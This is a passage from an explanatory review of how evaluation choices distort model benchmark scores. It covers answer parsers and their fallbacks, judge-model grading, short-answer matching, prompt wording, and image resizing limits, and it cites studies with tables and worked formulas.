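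Likelihood scoring can also fail by reading probabilities at a position where the model may not put its answer. Verma used four methods to score a model recorded as Qwen3-14B on 1,000 questions from the text benchmark MMLU. Three gave scores between 75.2% and 77.2%. The fourth wrapped the question in the model's chat format and read the letter probabilities at the first position of the reply, where this model did not reliably put its answer. It gave 21.1%, slightly below the 25% expected from guessing. The gap between this method and parsing generated text was 12.6 points for Llama-3.1-8B and 1.6 for Mistral-7B, so a method that works for one model may fail badly for another.

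A more careful version counts every spelling of an answer. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Look*, asked models whether an image contained a given object. They added up the probabilities of all tokens that spell "yes", whatever their capitals and spacing, and did the same for "no". If the totals are $P_Y$ and $P_N$, the model's answer counts as "yes" when

$$\frac{P_Y}{P_Y + P_N} > 0.5.$$

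This stops "Yes" and "yes" from competing with each other. But the formula compares only the two totals, so it returns an answer even when the model was about to write something else. If $P_Y$ is 0.1% and $P_N$ is 0.05%, the result is "yes" with an apparent confidence of 67%. When Zhao and colleagues removed the images, for example, two of their models produced neither "yes" nor "no", and the researchers left those results out.

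### When the parser misreads a clear answer

The ScienceQA parser also rejects clear answers. The official code accepts only the exact wording "The answer is X.", where X is the option letter, but the models usually wrote "The answer is (X)." The parser failed on 507 of Llama's replies, and 460 of those had the bracketed form. For each one, the code picked an option at random instead of using the model's answer.

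Llama's official score was 44.8%, but random picks contributed 30.3 points of that, and without them it would have scored 14.5%. When Hasan and Lwowski changed the pattern to accept brackets and marked the remaining unreadable replies wrong, the same replies scored 74.3%, which is 29.5 points above the official score. Llama's true performance was therefore much better than the official score indicated, even though random picks had raised that score. The researchers keep this result separate from their main findings because a prompt that asked for the exact wording would have made the failure less common.

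Even a parser that finds an answer in every reply can find the wrong one. Hasan and Lwowski also ran MMAD on Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, a model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. Its non-compliance rate was 0, so the fallback never ran. But the model's reasoning usually repeats the list of options, so the parser encounters several option letters before it reaches the answer.

MMAD comes with thirteen evaluation scripts that share a parser but use its output differently. Eleven keep the last matching letter, which gives the model a score of 78.4%, and two keep the first, which gives it 68.9%. The non-compliance rate does not reveal this 9.5-point gap (95% interval 6.4 to 13.1). In the 1,666 replies where the model finished reasoning, the last letter always matched the answer the model had stated, while the first letter differed from it 15.9% of the time.

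Keeping the last letter can also give the wrong answer. If a model writes "The answer is B, because the crack rules out D", the last letter is D. *Finding Answers in Thought Matters* (Jo, Lee and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar problem with questions that ask which statement is *not* correct. A parser that looks for phrases such as "is correct" may pick up one of the true statements the model considered.

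Developers therefore sometimes limit the part of the reply that the parser searches. MMMU's code searches the whole reply, but the code for its successor, MMMU-Pro, searches only the text after the last "Answer:". According to Hasan and Lwowski, neither benchmark's paper mentions the change. VLMEvalKit can separate the reasoning from the rest of the reply, but the user has to turn this option on.

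An answer can also be lost when the reply is stored. By default, VLMEvalKit saves replies in a spreadsheet whose cells hold at most 32,767 characters. If a model reasons at length, its reply can exceed this limit and be cut off before the answer, which normally comes at the end. The maintainers added a plain-text format in September 2025 and recommend it for models that write very long replies.

### The same replies, scored again

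These errors can be large even in research that isn't about scoring. Zhao and colleagues wanted to know whether training a model to recognise which part of an image it can see would harm its general abilities. They tested Qwen3-VL-8B on 425 MMMU questions, using VLMEvalKit without a judge model. The model scored 8.9%, far below chance, largely because the parser could not read its step-by-step replies.

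They kept the replies and wrote new extraction rules, which run in order until one succeeds:

- take the last phrase that explicitly states an answer
- take an option letter in bold type
- apply VLMEvalKit's own rule to the last non-empty line
- look for the text of exactly one option in the last 300 characters

Replies that still had no answer counted as wrong. The score rose to 55.1%, although the model's replies were the same. The new rules also changed how the scorer graded MMMU's open questions, so some of the 46-point increase may not come from reading option letters.

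Under the corrected parsing rules, the five retrained versions of the model scored between 54.1% and 56.5% on MMMU, so retraining had little effect on the score. With the original parser, a retrained version that differed only in giving shorter answers could have scored more than 40 points higher than the original model.

Verma found a similar spread on GSM8K, which consists of mathematical word problems without images. Qwen3-8B answered 1,319 of them once, and three extractors read the saved replies:

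| Extractor | Correct answers | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| The last number in the reply | 1,192 | 90.4% |
| The number after a marker of four hash signs | 1,159 | 87.9% |
| A number after "answer is", "final answer" or a closing equals sign, or else the last number | 720 | 54.6% |

The loosest extractor did worst because its patterns picked up wrong numbers, such as a step in the middle of a calculation. When no pattern matches, it takes the last number, as the extractor in the top row does, so the whole 36-point gap between them must come from wrong matches. Having it return no answer when no pattern matches would not have helped, because the errors came from replies where a pattern had matched. Verma doesn't claim that taking the last number is the best rule in general, and didn't compare the three extractors with a verified reading of every reply.

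### No single parser suits every model

Jo and colleagues tried five extraction rules on five open text models that reason before answering, and the best rule depended on the model, so a single standard parser may not suit every model. On GSM8K, Qwen3-32B scored 33.3% with a flexible rule from lm-evaluation-harness and 89.6% with a rule that recognises many ways of phrasing "the answer is". R1-Llama-8B scored higher with the flexible rule, at 69.2% against 63.1%. With the strictest rule, Qwen3-32B scored 3.3% and R1-Llama-8B scored 0.0%.

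On MMLU, three of the five models scored highest with the phrase-matching rule and the other two with rules that look for an option letter. A developer who tunes a parser on one model's replies may therefore unintentionally give that model an advantage.

Jo and colleagues propose asking the model again, by giving it its own reasoning followed by the word "Answer:" and reading the short reply. On MMLU, this raised every model's score by 1.2 to 5.0 points over its best extraction rule. A higher score alone doesn't prove that the reading is more accurate, but people who checked 300 disagreements between the new method and the rules also sided with the new method much more often. Because the extra step generates new text, it changes more than the scoring. A model that stopped in the middle of its reasoning gets another chance to answer, which it wouldn't get if only its saved reply were graded.

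### How many replies count as unreadable?

The non-compliance rate depends on the parser as well as on the model. *Core Knowledge Deficits in Multi-Modal Language Models* (2024) compares five ways of matching multimodal models' replies to the options:

| Method | Replies left unmatched |
|---|---|
| The reply is identical to an option, ignoring capitals | 53.0% |
| The reply contains exactly one option as a separate word | 31.4% |
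| The reply fits a template such as "Answer: B" | 8.2% |
| The language model Llama 3.1 70B reads the reply | 11.0% |
| Templates combined with a vote among four language models | 6.5% |

Non-compliance rates are comparable only between models whose replies went through the same parser. A model with "53% non-compliance" in one paper may therefore have behaved no worse than a model with 8% in another. A low rate also doesn't prove that the parser reads replies correctly, because the closest-option rule, if used as a parser, would match every reply to an option even if some matches were wrong.

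Rosenthal, Schmidt and colleagues (2025), in *Unexplored flaws in multiple-choice VQA make benchmarking unreliable*, chose not to use a parser. If the right answer is "A", the reply "A" is marked correct, but "A." and "A)" are marked wrong. Their scores therefore measure both whether the model knows the answer and whether it follows the format exactly. They also report coverage, the share of replies that consist of a valid option label, so readers can see how often a model failed to follow the format.

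With a reasonable parser and a model that follows instructions, few replies are lost. In *MMT-Bench*, a simple search for option letters succeeded on more than 87% of replies for most models and more than 99% for three, and later steps recovered some of the rest. *Supplementary Materials of MMCR* (2025) describes a parser for questions about scientific papers that accepts a reply if exactly one option letter appears in it, and otherwise looks for the text of exactly one option. The developers read all 109 of GPT-4o's answers that had been marked wrong and found only two parser errors. This shows that the parser missed few of GPT-4o's correct answers, but they don't report a similar check of the answers marked right, so it may have given credit that some replies didn't deserve.

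### The fallback inside VLMEvalKit

Running every benchmark through one toolkit makes the scoring more uniform but still leaves a choice of fallback. VLMEvalKit has two. When a judge model is available, the toolkit uses it to extract the answer, and Hasan and Lwowski found that the code picks an option at random if repeated attempts fail. When the user chooses to rely on the parser alone, the code records a fixed placeholder instead. In Zhao and colleagues' MMMU run, this meant that every multiple-choice reply the parser could not read counted as wrong.

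An unreadable reply to a four-option question therefore earns a quarter of a point on average in one configuration and nothing in the other. If neither the parser nor the judge could find an option in 20% of a model's replies, the random fallback would add about 5 percentage points to its score. Readers could not tell whether those points were included from a results table that gives only the toolkit's name.

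## When is a right answer marked wrong, and do judge models fix it?

*What Does Your Short-Answer VQA Score Actually Measure?* (Ye, Niu and colleagues, 2026) opens with an example from visual question answering (VQA) in which a model is shown a photograph of a jet on a runway and asked which airline it belongs to. The model answers "Air France", but the reference answer is "Airfrance", so a scorer that requires an exact match marks the reply wrong. The question has no options to choose from and the whole reply is the answer, so the error doesn't come from a parser or fallback.

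ANLS is less strict because it counts character edits and gives partial credit. If the scorer ignores capitals, the two strings differ by one space in ten characters, so the reply scores 0.9. But a full sentence such as "The airline is Air France" still scores 0.

### How many official errors are right answers?

Ye and colleagues gave more than 41,000 questions from six short-answer benchmarks to four open models, and smaller samples to GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. They told the models to answer in a single word or phrase. The official scorers marked about 37,000 replies wrong. The researchers then used a judge model, DeepSeek-Chat, to check whether each of these replies meant the same as a reference answer. The judge was given the question and its reference answers, but not the image.

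To check the first judge, DeepSeek-Chat, people reviewed 570 of the replies that official scoring had marked wrong. They agreed with 97.6% of its acceptances, and it had accepted 95.5% of the replies they considered right. A second judge, from Moonshot, gave the same verdict as DeepSeek-Chat on 89.5% of all the replies officially marked wrong. It accepted 33.7% of them, compared with 31.5% for DeepSeek-Chat.

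The table gives DeepSeek-Chat's results for the four open models, from the lowest to the highest.

| Benchmark | Official errors the judge accepted | Points this adds to the score |
|---|---|---|
| ST-VQA (text in photographs) | 28–48% | 7.5–10.8 |
| TextVQA (text in photographs) | 21–32% | 3.4–6.1 |
| DocVQA (documents) | 19–46% | 1.4–2.9 |
| InfographicVQA (infographics) | 7–9% | 1.8–3.7 |
| ChartQA, human-written part | 7–14% | 2.2–3.0 |
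| ChartQA, machine-generated part | 0–4% | 0–0.5 |

The two columns are linked. If $S$ is the official score in percent and $a$ is the share of errors the judge accepts, then

$$\text{points added} = (100 - S) \times a.$$

InternVL3-8B scored 84.3% on ST-VQA, and the judge accepted 47.7% of its answers marked wrong, which adds $15.7 \times 0.477 \approx 7.5$ points. The judge accepted almost the same share of Qwen2.5-VL-7B's answers marked wrong on DocVQA, but that model had already scored 93.8%, so it gained only 2.9 points. A developer who reads those DocVQA answers to decide what to fix will still find that nearly half are right.

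The commercial models were affected too. GPT-5.4's score on ST-VQA rose from 76.4% to 85.8%. On DocVQA, the judge accepted 78% of the GPT-5.4 replies that had been marked wrong, but that was only seven of nine replies in a sample of 200 questions.

All these corrections raise scores because the judge checked only replies that the official scorer had rejected. String metrics also give credit to wrong answers. For example, ANLS gives 0.9 to a date that is wrong by a year. Judging every reply would remove some of that credit, so the corrected scores may be too high.

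### Why signs and lists suffer more than numbers

A number can be written in only a few ways. The answer to "How many people?" is "4" or perhaps "four". For a question about a road sign, "STOP", "Stop sign" and "The sign says STOP" can all be right. Answers that copy text can also differ in where they stop copying, and lists can differ in their order, their punctuation and whether they contain "and".

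Ye and colleagues sorted the questions by type of answer. The last column gives the results for the four open models together.

| Type of answer | Reference | Reply marked wrong | Errors the judge accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number, date, or yes/no | 2014 | A full sentence that includes 2014 | 21.1% |
| Code or identifier | C-5 | The women's gym is located in C-5. | 21.4% |
| Text copied from the image | SEPTRA | SEPTRA Suspension | 36.4% |
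| Several items | Austria, Chile | Austria and Chile | 39.2% |

The type of answer accounts for only 2.4% of the variation in whether the judge overturned an error, while the benchmark accounts for 5.0%. The sorting rules also leave almost half of ST-VQA's questions outside these four types. And the judge overturned errors on numeric answers much less often on some benchmarks than on others. In the machine-generated part of ChartQA, 86% of the answers belong to the first type, yet the judge overturned at most 4% of any open model's errors. ChartQA's scorer allows numbers to be off by 5%, and its machine-generated reference answers may also be more uniform.

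Simple rules can recover some of the lost answers without a judge. Ye and colleagues wrote code that strips padding from replies, so that "Wednesday, May 3, 2006 at 9:00 a.m." becomes "May 3, 2006". Across the six benchmarks, this raised accuracy by 0.26 points, accepting more forms of the reference answer raised it by 1.06, and doing both raised it by 1.34. Processing all the open models' replies took about 45 seconds on one 80-core machine. But the rules recovered only 17% of the right answers that the judge found. Many of the others are paraphrases or alternative names, which string rules handle badly.

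### Harmless changes to the prompt

Ye and colleagues also rewrote the prompt in seven ways without changing the question. Five versions reworded the instruction, and two changed only the text around the question. They counted flips, meaning questions on which the official verdict changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right. Average flip rates for Gemma3-12B and InternVL3-8B ranged from 1.8% on the machine-generated part of ChartQA to 29.4% on InfographicVQA.

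Qwen2.5-VL-7B's scores changed so much with the prompt's wording that the researchers reported it separately. It scored 86.8% on TextVQA with the prompt "Reply with only the short exact answer," but 25.8% with a prompt for "a brief, exact answer", because it wrote long replies. Without this model, the average flip rate was 4.1% on ST-VQA, 5.5% on TextVQA, 15.3% on DocVQA and 22.7% on InfographicVQA.

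Some of these flips reflect real changes in what the models answered, since every new prompt produced new replies. Others may have occurred because some of the study's stored files lacked part of the list of accepted answers. The two changes to the surrounding text lowered official scores by 4.7 points on average, but raised them by 0.5 points once the researchers had restored the missing accepted answers.

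### A small verifier and its commercial rivals

A judge model that reads for meaning should be less sensitive to wording. Lee and colleagues trained their own verifier, which they used to check the two toolkits' POPE and GQA scores. They started from Qwen3-0.6B, a text model with 0.6 billion parameters, and trained it on replies from 16 models to 155 text, image, video and audio benchmarks. Several commercial models labeled the training examples, half of which were right answers and half wrong. The verifier writes a short explanation before each verdict and is small enough to run without a graphics card.

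Lee and colleagues tested it on 1,566 replies whose labels people had checked. The table also gives the price of grading 32 benchmarks once, about 130,000 replies in all.

| Judge | Accuracy | Cost of one pass |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 90.4% | $279 |
| GPT-5.5 | 90.2% | $324 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 89.8% | $234 |
| OmniEvaluator's verifier | 85.0% | Close to zero |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 84.3% | $56 |
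| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 83.5% | $97 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 82.8% | $49 |

Before training, Qwen3-0.6B was right only 56.1% of the time. The test included a disproportionate share of disputed replies, so all these judges would probably do better on ordinary ones. The verifier may have had an advantage over the cheaper commercial models, because its training examples came from Lee and colleagues' evaluation runs and the test replies probably did too.

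Across the two toolkits and two prompts, the verifier's scores for each model varied by less than 5 points on GQA and POPE, while the toolkits' own scores varied by about 30 to 88 points.

### Steady scores can still be wrong

The GQA results also show some of the verifier's mistakes. With VLMEvalKit's usual prompt, the 3B model scored 70.4% under strict matching and 64.7% under the verifier. A reply that matches the reference is right by the benchmark's own standard, so the verifier must have rejected matching replies on at least 5.7% of the questions. Replacing strict matching with the verifier here would have made the score less accurate.

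A judge also can't make up for a prompt that leads the model to give worse answers. On MMStar, lmms-eval's score for the 7B model fell from 62.7% with the usual prompt to 47.9% with the vague one. The verifier's score fell almost as far, from 61.5% to 48.0%, so the vague prompt probably made the replies worse, not just harder to read.

Grading some tasks takes more than comparing texts. MBPP, the benchmark of short programming problems, runs each program against a set of tests. Qwen2.5-Omni-7B passed on 50.4% of the problems, but the verifier, which cannot run code, accepted 86.5% of its programs. Some of that gap could come from working programs that the harness failed to extract from the replies. HyperCLOVAX-SEED-4B scored highest of three models on the tests, at 54.2%, but lowest with the verifier, at 76.2%.

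Nor can a judge help when the reference is wrong, because the reference is what it compares the reply with.

### Different judges give different scores

Changing the judge can change a score even when the replies stay the same. Wei, Li and colleagues (2026) had five judges grade two models' replies to the open-ended tasks in *CLBench-V*, a benchmark in which models have to learn from documents, figures and maps supplied with the question. The table shows the judges' scores, converted to percentages.

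| Judge | InternVL3.5-30B's replies | Qwen3.6-27B's replies | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 10.95 | 31.48 | 20.53 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 6.71 | 27.44 | 20.73 |
| Qwen3-30B | 7.42 | 26.76 | 19.34 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 7.05 | 24.23 | 17.18 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 6.86 | 28.67 | 21.81 |

The choice of judge moved InternVL's score by 4.2 points and Qwen's by 7.3. The smallest judge gave both models their highest scores, and all five judges ranked Qwen above InternVL. Wei and colleagues don't compare the judges with human labels, so their results can't show which judge was most accurate. All five judges come from the Qwen family, and scores might have varied more with judges from different developers.

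In the table, Qwen3.6-27B is both a judge and one of the two models judged. Wei and colleagues used it as the main judge for their published results. Of the five judges, it gave the largest gap between the scores for its own replies and those for InternVL's. A bias towards its own answers could explain this, but with only two models judged and no human labels, it could easily be a coincidence.

A judge can distort comparisons even if it has no favourites. Let $p$ be the share of a model's answers that are right, $t$ the share of right answers the judge accepts, and $f$ the share of wrong answers it accepts. The measured score is

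$$\hat{p} = tp + f(1-p).$$

If a judge is correct 95% of the time on right and wrong answers alike, then $t = 0.95$ and $f = 0.05$. A model that is right half the time scores 50%, which matches its true accuracy, but a model that is right 90% of the time scores 86%. The judge multiplies every gap between models by $t - f$, here 0.9, so the true gap of 40 points shrinks to 36. If $t$ and $f$ also depend on how a model words its answers, the judge can widen or narrow the gap.

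A more capable judge isn't always better. In *Overconfidence and Calibration in Medical VQA* (2026), a small judge, Qwen3-4B, agreed with GPT-5 on 92.2% of 500 replies. In many of the disagreements, GPT-5 was too strict. For example, it rejected "no disease" when the reference was "none". The researchers preferred a judge that errs towards strictness because accepting a wrong answer inflates accuracy.

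*SciEGQA* (2025), a benchmark of questions about scientific documents, takes a majority vote of five judge models from different developers. This limits the influence of any one judge, but every reply needs five verdicts. A vote also can't correct a mistake that most of the judges share.

### Using a model only to extract the answer

The judges described so far decide whether a reply is right. A model can instead extract the answer and leave the comparison to ordinary code. In MathVista, a language model first extracts a short answer, and code then applies the closest-option rule.

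Hasan and Lwowski measured how much the extraction step matters. When they applied the closest-option rule directly to the raw replies, it added a spurious 10 points compared with marking unreadable replies wrong. A page of working contains many characters that can resemble an option by accident. When they restored the extraction step, using a model on their own hardware, the added credit fell to 0.9 points. The rule then gave little unearned credit, but the extracted answers may not always have been the ones the tested model meant.

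An extractor can work without seeing the right answer, so it can't read that answer into a vague reply. Hasan and Lwowski tried this on the 130 MMAD replies that people had labelled. Claude Opus 4.8 worked under the same conditions as the human readers and agreed with them on 127. The three disagreements were borderline cases, such as a hedged reply.

### An audit that hardly needed its judge

In another study, replacing the judge with simple code made almost no difference. Degtiarev, Gromova and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs*, measured how often the image helps on MMStar, whose 1,500 questions are supposed to require it. They ran three models with and without the images. VLMEvalKit scored the replies with gpt-4o-mini as the judge, and the researchers then rescored them with code that looks only for an option letter.

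The three models' average accuracy was exactly the same with and without the image on 20.2% of the questions when the judge graded the answers, and on 19.8% when the letter-matching code did. Chance alone would produce about 17%. The researchers also sorted questions by whether the image was essential, helpful, useless or harmful. Switching between the two grading methods changed no category's share by more than 2.1 points and did not change their conclusions about MMStar.

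The totals don't show that 122 questions changed category, all because of gpt-5-nano, which answered in prose on about 10% of questions even when it had the image. The judge and the code agreed on every reply from the other two models, InternVL3-8B and Ristretto-3B. A judge that accepts answers the code rejected from only one model can greatly change how that model compares with the others, even if it hardly affects the average of all three.

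This result also depends on the question format. Degtiarev and colleagues repeated the audit on HallusionBench, a set of yes/no questions about misleading images, and the letter-matching code couldn't extract an answer from any reply. Code that looks for "yes" or "no" would presumably have done better. The failure came from using the wrong parser, and correcting that is easier than compensating for it with a judge model.

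### When a judge is worth its cost

A judge model adds little when the answer is a letter and the tested models reliably give one. The same may be true of short answers if the prompt sets a strict format and the models follow it. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing and Solving Are Not Enough for Vision-Language Models*, asked for answers in a labelled field. They rescored the saved replies with a looser rule that also accepted a valid last line with other text around it. Accuracy rose by 3.6 points for one model, by 1.1 for another and not at all for a third, and the study's conclusions did not change.

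A judge is easier to justify when the answers are names, copied text or lists, when some models answer in prose, or when the prompt differs from the one the scoring code was written for. On ST-VQA, string matching lowered the open models' scores by between 7.5 and 10.8 points, which is more than most judges' mistakes are likely to lower them. On the machine-generated part of ChartQA, it lowered scores by at most half a point, so a judge that misread even 1% of the replies could add more error than it removed.

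The cost of a judge model is rarely an obstacle for a single evaluation. Lee and colleagues estimate that grading eight image benchmarks once costs between $3.53 with GPT-5.4-mini and $23.52 with GPT-5.5. Costs are higher for developers who test many unfinished versions of a model. Running all 32 benchmarks 250 times would cost about $12,000 with GPT-5.4-mini and $70,000 with Claude Opus 4.8. Sending the judge only the replies that string matching rejects, as Ye and colleagues did, would reduce the cost but leave any wrongly accepted answers uncorrected.

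Drift is harder to plan for, because a provider can update a commercial judge between two evaluations, and a model's score may then change even though its replies have not. None of these studies measured how far scores drift over time. In CLBench-V, changing the judge moved scores by 4 to 7 points, which suggests that drift could have a large effect on open-ended tasks. A judge with downloadable weights avoids the problem as long as everyone keeps using the same copy, but it will keep making the same mistakes.

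Researchers can guard against changes in a commercial judge by testing each version on a fixed set of replies that people have already labelled. Hasan and Lwowski estimate that labelling takes about one person-day per benchmark. If a new version grades those replies differently from the old one, researchers can regrade their earlier results before comparing them with new ones, but only if they saved the replies behind those results.

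## How does image resizing change what is tested?

A model can answer a question about a small detail only if the detail is still visible in the image it receives. The harness may scale the image or re-encode it in a compressed format such as JPEG. The model's image processor then fits it to the sizes the model accepts. If the model runs as an online service, the service may shrink the image further or reject it. A judge model can't correct for lost detail, because the tested model never received it.

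### How pixels become visual tokens

The image processor divides the image into small squares, and an encoder turns these into visual tokens, the units that the language model processes. *Not All Error Yields to Scale* (Zhao, Dang and colleagues, 2026) compares two common designs.

InternVL's processor divides each image into a grid of tiles, with at most 12 tiles in this study. It picks a grid that matches the image's proportions and stretches or shrinks the image to fill it. Each tile measures 448 by 448 pixels and becomes 256 tokens. A small copy of the whole image counts as one more tile, so an image uses at most $13 \times 256 = 3{,}328$ tokens. The image's size hardly affects the choice of grid. Raising the long side from 224 to 2,048 pixels left the number of tiles unchanged for 70% of questions, so a blurry thumbnail can take up as many tokens as a sharp photo.

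Qwen-VL models resize the whole image and produce one token for each small square of the result, so a larger image gets more tokens. Over the same range of sizes, their average token count grew by a factor of 34 to 88.

A harness can change the tile limit or the pixel limit, and either change can greatly affect scores. Zhao and colleagues tested both on V\*Bench, which has 191 questions about tiny details in crowded scenes, using the original photos. InternVL3.5-8B scored 53.4% with a limit of one tile and 83.8% with a limit of 36. Qwen3-VL-8B gained 42.4 points when its limit rose from 64 tokens to 16,384. On three other benchmarks, InternVL gained 7 to 14 points and Qwen gained 10 to 30. With only 100 questions per benchmark, just two of those six gains were statistically clear, both for Qwen.

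VLMEvalKit's default pixel limits for the Qwen-VL family allow roughly 1,300 to 16,300 tokens per image if each token covers 28 by 28 pixels, as in Qwen2-VL and Qwen2.5-VL. The limits in Qwen's own demo allow roughly 260 to 1,300. Switching between these ranges is a much smaller change than going from 64 tokens to 16,384, so it would probably change scores by less than 42 points, but it could still lower scores on questions about small details.

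### A 20-pixel car in a large photo

*Know When to Zoom* (Vohra and Xu, 2026) gives the example of a drone photo of a parking lot, 8,000 pixels wide and 6,000 high, in which one car is 20 pixels wide. A user asks what colour the car is.

Claude's current limits are 2,576 pixels on the long side and 4,784 tokens, each covering 28 by 28 pixels. Shrinking the photo to 2,576 by 1,932 pixels would satisfy the first limit, but it would need $92 \times 69 = 6{,}348$ tokens. The service therefore shrinks it to about 2,212 by 1,659, and the car's width becomes

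$$20 \times \frac{2212}{8000} \approx 5.5 \text{ pixels}.$$

One token now covers a square about 100 pixels wide in the original photo, so the car takes up about a fifth of a token's width.

The same file would be a different test on other services. The host of the open model Qwen3.8-27B allows 16,384 tokens per image, each covering 32 by 32 pixels, and shrinking the photo to fit would leave the car about 12 pixels wide. OpenAI's default setting keeps photos at full size but rejects any that need more than 30,000 patches of 32 by 32 pixels. This photo needs $250 \times 188 = 47{,}000$, so the user would get an error message.

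The table shows the rules for every service Vohra and Xu tested, and what each service does to a smaller photo of 4,000 by 3,000 pixels.

| Service | Setting | Rule | Size the model receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | Native | At most 2,576 pixels on the long side and 4,784 tokens | 2,212 × 1,659 |
| Claude | Standard, the limit for earlier models | At most 1,568 pixels on the long side and 1,568 tokens | 1,270 × 952 |
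| Gemini | Low | At most 280 tokens | About 1,300 pixels on the long side |
| Gemini | Medium | At most 560 tokens | About 1,700 pixels on the long side |
| Gemini | High, same as the default | At most 1,120 tokens | About 2,300 pixels on the long side |
| Gemini | Ultra high | At most 2,240 tokens | About 3,400 pixels on the long side |
| OpenAI | Auto, the default | Full size, but rejects images above 30,000 patches | 4,000 × 3,000 |
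| OpenAI | High | At most 2,500 patches | 1,824 × 1,368 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Host's default | At most 16,384 tokens | 4,000 × 3,008 |

Google doesn't publish how many pixels a Gemini token covers, so the Gemini sizes are estimates based on what the model could read. OpenAI's guide doesn't cover the study's two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6.1 Sol, so the researchers worked out the rules for them by sending images and checking which ones the service accepted and how many tokens it counted. Vendors can change any of these rules, which may change a benchmark score even if the model and the harness stay the same.

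### An eye exam for models

To measure how much detail reaches a model, Vohra and Xu tested seven models with something like an optician's letter chart. Each image showed a random five-character code on a plain background, circled in red to make it easy to find. They used ten text sizes, with capital letters from 4 to 128 pixels tall, and four background sizes, from 1,024 by 768 to 8,000 by 6,000 pixels. A model's readable size is the letter height at which it reads half the codes exactly.

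On the smallest background, every model could read letters of 6 pixels or less. On the largest, the minimum readable size rose from 4.2 to 12.0 pixels for Claude Sonnet 5.5 and from 4.2 to 13.2 pixels for Gemini 3.8 Flash at its high setting.

Claude's two limits allow a more direct test of whether shrinking is the cause. On large images, the native setting keeps 1.74 times as many pixels per side as the standard one. If shrinking explains everything, letters should need to be 1.74 times as tall under the standard limit. The measured ratio on the largest background was 1.73 for Claude Haiku 5.5 and 1.78 for Sonnet. On the second largest it was only about 1.55 for both, so the explanation is good but incomplete. Qwen3.8-27B's results don't fit it well either. Its host left the three smaller backgrounds at full size, yet the model's readable size still grew from 5.4 to 9.0 pixels as the background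 got larger. Apparently, a large image can make small text harder to read even when the image isn't shrunk.

### Tiles and rejected photos

The same study used 601 multiple-choice questions from V\*Bench and two other high-resolution benchmarks, all about small details in real photos. The researchers sent each photo whole, then as an overview with four or nine overlapping tiles cut from the original. They also tried a two-step zoom, in which they asked the model which part of the photo it needed and then sent a close-up of that part with the overview. The table gives accuracy in percent.

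| Model | Whole photo | Up to nine tiles | Two-step zoom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 59.2 | 73.7 | 73.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 72.4 | 83.5 | 81.0 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 58.6 | 70.5 | 72.2 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 68.1 | 80.5 | 83.0 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 38.6 | 65.7 | 70.2 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 50.7 | 83.7 | 82.2 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 71.5 | Not tested | Not tested |

Tiles raised the Claude and Gemini scores by 11.1 to 14.5 points. Only part of this gain came from avoiding the shrinking. On the 304 photos that Claude received at full size anyway, tiles still added 12.2 points for Haiku and 5.3 for Sonnet. Vohra and Xu think tiles also help because a small object fills more of each image. A harness that cuts photos into tiles therefore preserves detail and also makes the test easier, because it does part of the searching for the model.

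Sol's rise from 50.7% to 83.7% has a different cause. OpenAI's default setting rejected the whole photo for 215 of the 601 questions, and the researchers counted each rejection as a wrong answer. Sol answered about 305 of the other 386 correctly. Its score is then either

$$\frac{305}{601} \approx 50.7\% \qquad \text{or} \qquad \frac{305}{386} \approx 79.0\%,$$

depending on whether rejected photos stay in the denominator. This is a scoring choice, much like the choice of fallback for an unreadable reply, except that here the model never had a chance to reply.

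Another result from the study shows that the rejected photos were not especially hard. The study tested a rule for deciding before each call whether to send a photo whole or in tiles. Under this rule, OpenAI's models received every accepted photo whole and only the rejected ones in tiles. Sol scored 83.0% this way, so it answered about 90% of the previously rejected questions correctly. Tiling the accepted photos as well added less than a point.

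Counting rejections as errors makes sense for measuring what a customer gets from the service with its default settings, but it is misleading as a measure of the model's visual ability. Sol ranked sixth of the seven models on whole photos, well behind Sonnet, but was practically tied with Sonnet when tiles were used. Dropping the rejected questions isn't a complete solution either, because Sol would then be tested on different photos from its competitors, unless the researchers dropped the same questions for every model.

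A wrong answer can also mean different things for different models. Vohra and Xu added a "not enough detail to tell" option and looked at questions that a model got right with tiles but wrong with the whole photo. The Claude and Gemini models chose that option for about half of these questions. Otherwise, Gemini's models were always confident in their wrong answers, while Claude's usually reported low confidence. All of these replies count as wrong when measuring accuracy, although "can't tell" is the best possible answer when the service has erased the detail.

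### Which questions depend on image size?

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Res-Bench*, asked eight models the same 1,200 questions at 12 image sizes, from 112 to 1,344 pixels on the long side. The models are old now, but few other studies cover so many sizes and kinds of question. Four of the models show the general pattern (accuracy in percent):

| Model | 112 pixels | 448 pixels | 896 pixels | 1,344 pixels |
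|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL | 36.2 | 53.2 | 59.8 | 59.9 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 42.0 | 57.1 | 59.6 | 59.5 |
| GPT-4o | 42.3 | 51.0 | 54.8 | 56.7 |
| InternVL-2.5 | 40.3 | 53.3 | 55.7 | 55.6 |

Most of the improvement came below 448 pixels, and scores changed little above 896. Qwen2.5-VL ranked seventh of the eight models at the smallest size and first at the largest, though only 0.4 points ahead of Gemini.

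The effect varied greatly by task. Li and colleagues fitted a straight line to the results for each of six abilities. Between the smallest and largest sizes, the line rises by only about 2 points for coarse perception (understanding a scene as a whole) but by about 46 for reading text. The line is only a rough summary for text, because scores rise steeply at first and then level off. Detailed perception, logic and mathematics fell in between, and their scores often moved up and down from one size to the next.

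The benefit of tiles also depends on the type of photo. In Vohra and Xu's tests, tiles raised Claude and Gemini accuracy by 14 to 21 points on satellite and aerial images, but by only 2 to 11 on images from monitoring cameras. An object's size alone is a poor predictor of whether a model will need a closer view. The typical target in V\*Bench is 36 pixels across, well above the size at which the models could read letters, but tiles still raised accuracy by 8 to 18 points.

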